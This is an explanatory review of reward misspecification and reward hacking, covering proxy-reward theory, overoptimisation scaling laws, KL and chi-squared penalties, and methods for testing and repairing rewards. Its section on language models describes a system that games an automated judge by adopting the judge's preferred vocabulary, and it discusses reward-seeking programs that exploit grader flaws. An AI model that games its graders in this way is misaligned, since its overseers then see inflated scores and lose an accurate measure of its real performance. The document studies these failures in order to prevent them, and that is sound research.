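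An action that succeeds twice as often as average appears twice as often among the successes. Imitation therefore multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, calculated with the proxy. Averaging the true advantages over the new probabilities gives

gain = correlation × (spread of true Q) × (spread of proxy Q)/(average proxy Q)

The spreads are standard deviations over the actions of the current policy, and the correlation is between the true and proxy advantages. Russo compares this with the gain from imitating true successes:

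proxy gain/true gain = correlation × √(proxy influence/true influence)

The influence of the actions in a state is the square of the spread of Q divided by its average. It is high if the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success. A proxy is therefore useful if it agrees with the true advantages and separates the actions clearly.

If we treat the rewards in the five-output example as chances of success, the correlation is 0.93 and the influences are nearly equal. One round of imitation raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.65, an increase equal to 92 per cent of the gain from imitating true successes.

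The correlation depends on the current policy, so it changes from round to round. The true reward peaks at 0.70 after four rounds. By then output a has disappeared and b is uncommon, so the choice is mostly between c, d and e, which the proxy ranks in exactly the wrong order. The correlation has fallen to about −0.17, and a fifth round lowers the true reward, which is down to 0.13 after 50 rounds.

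A stronger signal can make up for some loss of agreement between the proxy and the true reward. Russo considers a choice among 100 options with scores between 0 and 1. One option is reliable and averages 0.9. The other 99 are volatile, averaging 0.5 with scores often close to 0 or 1. If success means scoring above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds 92 per cent of the time and a typical volatile one 30 per cent, so a round of imitation strongly favours the reliable option. Imitating successes at a moderately high threshold like this raises the average score more than imitating in proportion to the score itself. But if success means scoring above 0.99, a volatile option succeeds about 6 per cent of the time and the reliable one less than 2 per cent. Imitation then favours the volatile options, and the average score can fall.

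Russo proves that imitating true successes never lowers the overall success rate, but this guarantee does not hold for imitating proxy successes. The formula also covers one state at a time and assumes perfect imitation, while a real program learns from a limited number of attempts.

### Errors that help and errors that slow learning

Many programs learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of outputs a little at a time in the direction that raises the average proxy reward fastest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on this process.

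In the paper's simplest case, each output has a number called a logit that determines its probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage. If two outputs have the same advantage, the logit of the more common one therefore changes faster.

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and the remaining outputs all have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre output's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The program soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and then hardly learns because it rarely tries anything else. The paper proves that learning to produce the best output can take arbitrarily long if that output is rare enough at the start.

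Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1. The mediocre output's logit no longer grows, and the program moves directly towards the best output. The error therefore speeds up learning of the true objective, even though it changes the ordering of policies. For example, the proxy ranks a policy that is usually bad and occasionally excellent above one that is always mediocre.

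A proxy can also slow learning down even if it ranks every policy correctly. If a designer divides every reward by 1,000 and leaves the learning rate alone, the ranking stays the same but every update is 1,000 times smaller. A proxy that ranks the best output first can also slow learning if it mistakenly gives a middling reward to a common, bad output, because the program may stall at that output.

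Errors on very rare outputs are benign only for a limited time. The paper's guarantee requires the starting probability of these outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Similarly, output e in the five-output example makes almost no difference with two draws but decides the result with 1,000.

The proofs cover a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients. They show that an error's effect depends on the starting policy and the learning method as well as on the error's size.

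### Running into the edge of what is possible

Nearly every inexact proxy ranks some policies wrongly, as the previous section explained, but this does not show when training will reach those policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of occupancy measures to explain why the true return can start to fall as the proxy return rises. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces, and each reward defines the direction in which its return rises fastest.

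Suppose a lap has two corners. In the first, the car takes the fast line with probability x, and doing so earns 2 points under both rewards. In the second, it cuts across the kerb with probability y. Cutting the kerb earns 1 point for progress under the proxy but loses 1 point under the true reward, because it damages the car. The expected proxy return is 2x + y, and the expected true return is 2x − y.

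| Stage | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Car always takes the fast line | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Optimisation complete | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first the optimiser raises x twice as fast as y, and the true return rises because the gain from the fast line outweighs the damage from the kerb. Once x reaches 1, the optimiser can raise the proxy only by cutting the kerb more often, so the true return falls.

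In general, the true return rises at first if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees and the policy lies inside the shape. Each time the optimiser meets a new face it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance moved, so late gains in the proxy are small.

Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. The designer first sets a limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

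proxy gain/distance moved < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the two-corner lap, the angle is about 53 degrees and the steepest possible gain is 2.24 points per unit of distance, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stage of training gains 2.24 points per unit and the second gains 1, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops training as soon as the car always takes the fast line, where the true return is highest. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 26 degrees, the threshold would be 0.98 and training could safely continue, because no true reward that close to the proxy penalises cutting the kerb.

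Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small grids, trees and random tasks with up to 512 states. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell. A fall was less likely when the angle was small, and less severe when the program gave little weight to future rewards. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The rule also offers no protection if the designer underestimates the angle.

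### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Designers often try to limit over-optimisation by penalising a program for moving away from its starting policy. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the starting probability of output x and P(x) is the new one, the divergence is

KL = sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs

The KL penalty grows as the optimised policy moves away from the original one, and is zero if nothing has changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this penalty works depends on how quickly errors in the proxy become rarer as they get larger.

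An error has a light tail if its probability of exceeding t eventually falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the starting policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a million and average 2,000. If a new policy produces them 1 per cent of the time, the average proxy reward rises by about 20, while the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.08.

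*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the corresponding limit for normal distributions. A policy with KL divergence K can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the quantity's standard deviation. The last column of the table applies this limit to an error with σ = 1.

| Errors the policy targets | New probability | KL divergence | Proxy gain, heavy tail | Largest gain, normal error |
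|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.015 | 200 | 0.17 |
| Above 10 million | 0.01% | 0.0022 | 2,000 | 0.07 |

With the heavy tail, the proxy reward grows tenfold from row to row while the divergence shrinks. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the policy can target even rarer outputs. If the true reward has a light tail, its average hardly changes when the divergence is close to zero, so the policy earns a very large proxy reward with almost no improvement at the task. Applying the penalty to occupancy measures instead of individual actions does not remove this weakness.

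When the proxy's error has light tails, optimising the proxy with a KL penalty can raise the true reward. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a KL divergence of 2, the policy that maximises the proxy raises it by 2.83 points, and half of that gain is true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

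Whether the proxy's error is independent of the true reward matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normally distributed, and the proxy has errors only on outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. Yet almost every output with a very high proxy score has a true reward in that range, because large errors are much more common than exceptionally good outputs. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore stops improving the true reward.

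When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for language, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring input they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny share of possible inputs, so others with even higher scores may exist. But if the tails are light, the reversals that researchers have measured in language models are more likely to come from errors that depend on the true reward.

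### Valued things that the proxy omits

A proxy can also be accurate about everything it measures but leave out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this with a world that has several valued attributes, only some of which the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

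Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Total utility is 18.8. As the program shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and the other two are zero. By then utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start.

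Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the program could reduce an omitted attribute a little further and use the resources for one that the proxy includes. They also prove that the loss has no limit if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed, bounded set. This second condition means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while utility stays above that level.

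This condition excludes some simple trade-offs. If two attributes are worth one point each and always trade one for one, taking from one to increase the other never changes the total. The recommendation system does worse because each additional unit of revenue takes more resources than the last.

The results also assume that the attributes compete for the same resources, that utility always rises with each of them, and that the program optimises the proxy completely. A racing reward that omits tyre wear fits the model when going faster always wears the tyres more. It fits less well if smoother steering makes the car faster and also reduces wear, since the program may then preserve the tyres without being rewarded for it. Because utility rises at first in the example, a program that stops early can leave the designer better off.

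### Sudden falls and smooth curves

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They made the programs more capable mainly by giving them larger neural networks. Greater capability lowered the true reward for five of the proxies, abruptly in four of those cases.

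In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled cars joining a highway. The true objective included short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped them on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which were more numerous, could travel faster, but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

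Tests at low capability did not reveal this change, because the smaller networks had not found the strategy. Other increases in capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in a traffic task while the proxy stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. The true reward fell even though it was strongly correlated with the proxy in most cases. The five-output example shows how this can happen, since its correlation starts at 0.93 and turns negative as the policy changes.

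Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found smoother reversals in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and defined the true reward. The team trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against these proxies and fitted curves to the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

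best-of-n sampling: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to its starting level at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

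Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak in true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger language model was therefore no more prone to over-optimisation here, unlike the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so divergence is not a consistent measure of optimisation strength across methods.

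*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model.

Aouad and colleagues added the amount of preference data to this picture. In their theoretical model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of K allow a gain roughly proportional to

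√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the program can do no better than choose the best of those. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9 above. The formula also implies that designers should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

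In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak true reward with noise-free labels, and about 95 per cent with noisy ones. A curve proportional to ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but the data rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

### Weights, selection and prompts

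A designer can optimise a language model by changing its weights, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares simplified versions of these methods in the five-output example. The simplified weight change can shift probability freely between the outputs, with a penalty for leaving the starting probabilities. The simplified prompt can only tilt the probabilities in one fixed direction by a limited amount.

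| Method | Highest true reward | True reward under strongest optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Prompt | not reported | 0.60 |

The prompt method does best under the strongest optimisation because it cannot move all the probability onto output e. However, when Wahi moves the largest error to the most common output, a, which then has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0.9, all three methods make the true reward worse. The prompt method ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87, because a small budget that keeps it from reaching a distant error can still be enough to reach a nearby one.

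These results show that the ranking of training, selection and prompting depends on where the proxy's errors lie. They can't be used to rank the three methods in real systems, because the probabilities are invented and the methods' strongest settings aren't equivalent.

### Can a capable optimiser make any fixed proxy catastrophic?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a much stronger result under stronger assumptions. It considers consequentialist objectives, such as lap time, which score the outcome but not the actions that led to it.

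Marklund and colleagues' model contains a very large number of possible outcomes, most of them bad, and the optimiser knows exactly how to bring about those that are attainable. A policy chosen without any knowledge of the world does little, so it leaves a tolerable situation roughly as it was. An optimiser that pursues an unrelated reward almost always produces a bad outcome. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two outcomes.

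They then calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

p is the highest probability, averaged over possible worlds, with which a capable program could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability slightly above the value of pursuing an unrelated reward. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 billion comparisons. The requirement is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable and must describe good ones for every case.

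The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. In practice, similar outcomes tend to have similar rewards. Two laps that differ by a centimetre take almost the same time, and a learned reward model is useful only because it generalises from the examples it has seen. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes so that all members of a group have the same reward. The bound stays large if each whole group is as hard to reach as a single outcome. But if a capable program could nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the power grid keeps running", p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about 4.

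The proof also requires the true reward to be independent of which outcomes are attainable, which excludes worlds where attainable outcomes tend to be good. It assumes, too, that the program maximises the proxy exactly, which no current training method does. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which a fixed proxy leads to catastrophe, but does not show that real tasks meet them.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy, optimised to some level, does better than the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not give a way to find that level for a given proxy.

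### Language models that please the grader

Training for language models often uses tests or another model's judgement in place of a direct measure of success. Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompts. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

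A partial score can also leave a task half done even when the model doesn't game the score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* describes experiments in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. Half-points don't change which response is best, so the failure to learn the second constraint comes from how the model learns. In other cases, the model learned both constraints quickly with half-points and failed without them.

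Adopting the judge's vocabulary exploits a flaw in the proxy, but exploiting a proxy is different from seeking reward. A program may exploit a flaw through a fixed habit, such as using phrases that scored well in training, and keep the habit after the grader stops rewarding it. A reward-seeking program uses information about the grader to choose whatever is likely to score highest, so its behaviour changes when that information changes. It can behave well under an accurate grader. The two programs may act identically throughout training, so a high rate of exploitation does not show which one training has produced.

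If a designer corrects a flaw in the grader, further training should remove a habit that depended on the flaw, but a reward-seeking program could still exploit the next flaw it found.

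## How to test and repair a proxy

A designer can find many faults in a proxy before any training by using it to score a few laps. Other faults appear only when a trained program exploits them. If the designer may not notice these in time, the remaining option is to limit how far the program can optimise the proxy.

### Ranking a few laps before training

People find it hard to score a drive consistently, but they usually agree on which of two drives is better. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used such judgements to test published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning and examined ten in detail. One test compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those wrongly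 scored the crash higher. A reward based only on progress also fails this test, because the car earns points for the distance it covers before crashing but none for staying parked.

A designer can learn a good deal about a racing reward by scoring just three laps of a 4,000-metre track. One driver laps cleanly at 50 metres per second, another laps cleanly at 40, and a third drives at 50 but crashes after 3,000 metres. The designer ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The table gives their scores under five proxies, where b is the discount rate per second and the time penalty is one point per second.

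| Proxy | Fast, clean | Slow, clean | Fast, crashed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, no discounting | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.82 |
| Progress, b = 0.2 | 250.00 | 199.99+ | 249.99+ | 0.33 |
| Progress, b = 0.01 | 2,753 | 2,528 | 2,256 | 1 |
| Time penalty | −80 | −100 | −60 | −0.33 |
| Time penalty, 100 points off for a crash | −80 | −100 | −160 | 1 |

The last column is the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed as a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking:

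(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for perfect agreement. Undiscounted progress ranks two pairs correctly and ties the third, so its coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

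At b = 0.2, the crash barely lowers the third driver's score because the lost metres are a minute away, so the crashed lap scores higher than the slow one. The crash ranks first under the plain time penalty. Potential-based shaping that meets the conditions given earlier would not change any of these rankings.

The coefficient measures only how well the orderings of the sampled laps agree. Undiscounted progress scores higher than progress at b = 0.2, even though it ties the two clean laps and progress at b = 0.2 ranks the best lap first. Progress at b = 0.01 scores a perfect 1, but on the earlier 200-metre course it would still rank the slower driver A above driver B. The sample therefore needs varied laps, including some that are close in quality. Muslimani and colleagues generated their sample with programs partly trained on different rewards.

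The coefficient also ignores the size of the differences, which matters when a policy takes risks. Knox and colleagues test this by finding the gamble that has the same expected reward as a safe choice. With the 100-point crash penalty, a driver who finishes the fast lap with probability p and otherwise crashes has an expected score of −80p − 160(1 − p). This equals the slow lap's −100 at p = 0.75, so a policy that maximises expected reward would risk up to a 25 per cent chance of crashing to save 20 seconds. A designer who would accept only a 1 per cent chance needs a crash penalty of 2,020 points. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, though one came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

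Knox and colleagues add checks for missing goals, for penalties that count the same harm twice, and for rewards that encourage a style of driving instead of a result. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly had rewards for driving style, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners compared pairs of rewards for a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the true score, so it contained no human mistakes.

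### Tuning the reward to one program

All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, training the program, watching what it did, then adjusting the reward and training again. Serena Booth and colleagues warned in 2023 that this method can overfit the reward to the learning algorithm used in the trials.

Suppose a designer tries several wall penalties, training a car for an hour with each. The largest makes the inexperienced car stop dead, so the designer chooses a smaller one that produces tidy laps. The final program then trains for a week and learns to scrape the wall, because doing so earns more reward despite the penalty. The smaller penalty had seemed to work only because the program hadn't yet learned to scrape after an hour. Tuning the reward this way also biases comparisons between algorithms, since it favours whichever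 one the designer used for tuning.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of adjustment: tuning a separate shaping reward, and changing the true reward after realising that it misdescribes the task. Retraining with another algorithm, or for much longer, can reveal whether the designer has made other kinds of adjustment.

The alignment coefficient lets a designer adjust weights without training a program each time. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Rewards tuned with the coefficient led to landings on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for rewards tuned without it. The groups had only six and five members. People using the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average.

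The same researchers then automated the tuning. They replaced the coefficient with a smooth version, the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of two drives, y is 1 if the first is better and −1 if the second is, and α sets how sharply the function responds. In Gran Turismo 7, they labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used them to learn the weight on progress, leaving the other reward terms fixed.

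| Method | Weight on progress | Mean lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Logistic loss | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Smooth coefficient | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Some pairs were inconsistent with any positive weight. Under the logistic loss, these pairs influenced the weight enough to cancel out the others, much as the large speed differences did in the earlier engineer example. The tanh function flattens out for pairs the model gets badly wrong, so they hardly affect the weight.

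### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward as computer code, and they make recognisable mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5 per cent of the time. In other cases, the language model misread the simulator's codes for actions or wrote rewards that used information the simulator did not provide. Rewards too small to guide learning were rarer.

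To fix this, the team ran a trial of 500 episodes and then diagnosed the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 per cent, the system warned the language model that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task. The model then rewrote the code, up to three times. The table shows final success rates on two tasks, averaged over about ten runs.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
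|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing only the scores | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with scores, list and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of common mistakes seems to account for much of the gain. The diagnosis made a further difference, but that could be due to chance. In a stricter test with three language models, the first attempt also had the list and a full description of the simulator. Revision then changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Generating several candidates and improving the best worked about as well on the same budget.

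A diagnosis can also do harm if it measures the wrong thing. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot reached a return of 525, compared with 882 when it trained for the same total time on its standard reward.

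### Choosing the policy by the true objective

Lap time may be a poor training signal, but it is easy to measure once a car can finish a lap. A designer can therefore train on the proxy, time some laps at regular intervals and keep the policy with the best times instead of the one with the highest proxy return. For every reward it compared, the Gran Turismo 7 team selected policies by the driving measures it cared about.

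Recording both scores also helps locate a fault. If the proxy return rises while lap times get worse, the proxy is rewarding the wrong change. To test a suspicious habit more closely, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring the drive as it happened and again with the habit edited out. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the habit. The earlier comparison of braking and scraping round a half-turn was a test of this kind. Knox and colleagues examined eight papers with shaped rewards in detail, and only three reported the return, so readers of the other five could not tell a bad reward from weak training.

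Choosing the best of many measurements makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 20 saved policies all average 80 seconds per lap, and each measured time has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The fastest will appear to lap in about 79.1 seconds. Timing the chosen policy again on new laps removes this bias. The method still can't help when the true objective is too slow, costly or dangerous to measure, or when even a short period of bad behaviour is unacceptable.

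### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

In those cases the designer can start from a policy known to be acceptable, called the reference policy, and limit how far training moves away from it. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan formalised this idea in 2025. They call a proxy r-correlated if, over the states and actions the reference policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is r > 0. The two rewards may differ in any way elsewhere. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy had.

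Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals

r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. A new policy can raise the proxy and still do badly if it moves towards states where the error is negative. How badly depends on how far its occupancy measure has moved. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures this by dividing the new frequency of each state and action by the old one, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the reference policy's visits.

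If g is the gain in average proxy reward, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that

true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For positive g, the right-hand side is positive exactly when g exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues' method maximises g minus this product, which acts as a penalty that grows with the divergence and shrinks as the correlation improves.

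The five-output example from the previous section illustrates the bound. Its r is 0.93 when the starting probabilities are the reference policy. The table shows the gains converted back to the original units.

| New policy | Proxy reward | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always c | 0.80 | 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Always d | 0.92 | 27.6 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Always e | 1.00 | 199 | −1.07 | −0.21 |
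| 74% c, 22% d, 4% e | 0.83 | 4.1 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Output e has the highest proxy reward, but it was so rare at the start that the bound allows for a large loss. The policy in the last row has the best guarantee. Its true reward is 0.76, compared with 0.10 after unrestricted optimisation.

The squared ratio makes this penalty stricter than the KL penalty on rare outputs. In the earlier table of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence shrank as the policy targeted rarer errors. The chi-squared divergence instead rises from about 100 to about a million.

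Many training methods compare action probabilities instead, which can miss a large change in the states the policy visits. Suppose that at the start of a 400-step drive, the reference driver turns onto the grass 1 per cent of the time and then stays there. A new policy turns onto the grass half the time and otherwise acts identically. Averaged over the 400 decisions, the KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.004. But the car spends half its time on the grass instead of 1 per cent, and the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 24. Because return depends on the occupancy measure, a bound on the loss in return must account for this shift.

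### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues consider every reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. The worst case has an exact formula, the right-hand side of the bound above, so they can maximise the bound directly.

They compared this with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on five tasks. Three were the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues used. In the fourth, an agent waters tomatoes but gets a false bonus for standing at a sprinkler. In the fifth, a small reward model is used to train a language model, and a much larger reward model provides the true reward. The table gives the true return, where higher is better.

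| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method beat the reference policy on all five tasks, while the older method fell below it on the pandemic task. But the older method earned more true reward on three tasks, so protecting against the worst reward meant losing some performance under the true one. The older method also had an advantage because its penalty strength is usually tuned using the true reward.

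The guarantees were weak. In standardised units, where the reference policy scores zero by definition, the worst-case return on the traffic task improved from about −19,600 to −268. The worst-case return was negative on every task, so the bound did not guarantee any of the improvements in the table.

Knowing more about the true reward helps. In another version, Liu and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The worst-case return rose to 0.20 on the traffic task and 0.65 on the pandemic task. These guarantees fail if the list of features is wrong. With the features that the true rewards used, the worst-case returns were −0.12 and −0.17. The worst-case weights also show which features a policy neglects.

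### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to doubt the written reward wherever the designer had no reason to think about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 under the name inverse reward design. The program treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and applies Bayes' rule:

P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended, training tasks) × P(intended)

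The middle term assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the tasks they have in mind.

Suppose a racing reward has no term for standing water. The program starts by assigning equal probability to two possibilities: the designer doesn't mind water, or would deduct 50 points for driving through it. If none of the training tracks had puddles, the designer would have written the same reward in either case, so the probabilities stay equal. On a new track, a shortcut through a puddle gains 10 points before any penalty. The expected penalty is 25 points, so the shortcut's expected value is 10 − 25 = −15 and the car goes around the puddle.

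If puddles lay on the fastest line of the training tracks, the lack of a water penalty suggests that the designer doesn't mind water. A designer who disliked it would have seen cars splash through the puddles and would probably have added a penalty. If such a designer would forget to do so only 5 per cent of the time, the probability that the designer dislikes water falls to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent, and the shortcut is worth 7.6 points.

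The program can represent uncertainty only about features it has been given, so its list of possible features must include water. It also needs prior probabilities for the features' weights and a realistic model of how designers make mistakes. Finally, it must calculate what behaviour each alternative reward would have produced in training, which takes a lot of computing power for large tasks.

### What the protection costs

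The distance penalty depends on an estimate of r, which requires measuring or judging the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A small sample can make the estimate badly wrong. In the five-output example, a sample of twenty outputs has a 44 per cent chance of containing neither d nor e. The estimated correlation is then almost exactly 1, which removes nearly all of the penalty. Too low an estimate can also lead to a worse policy. If the designer sets r to 0.5 instead of 0.93, the policy with the best guarantee has a true reward of 0.65 instead of 0.76.

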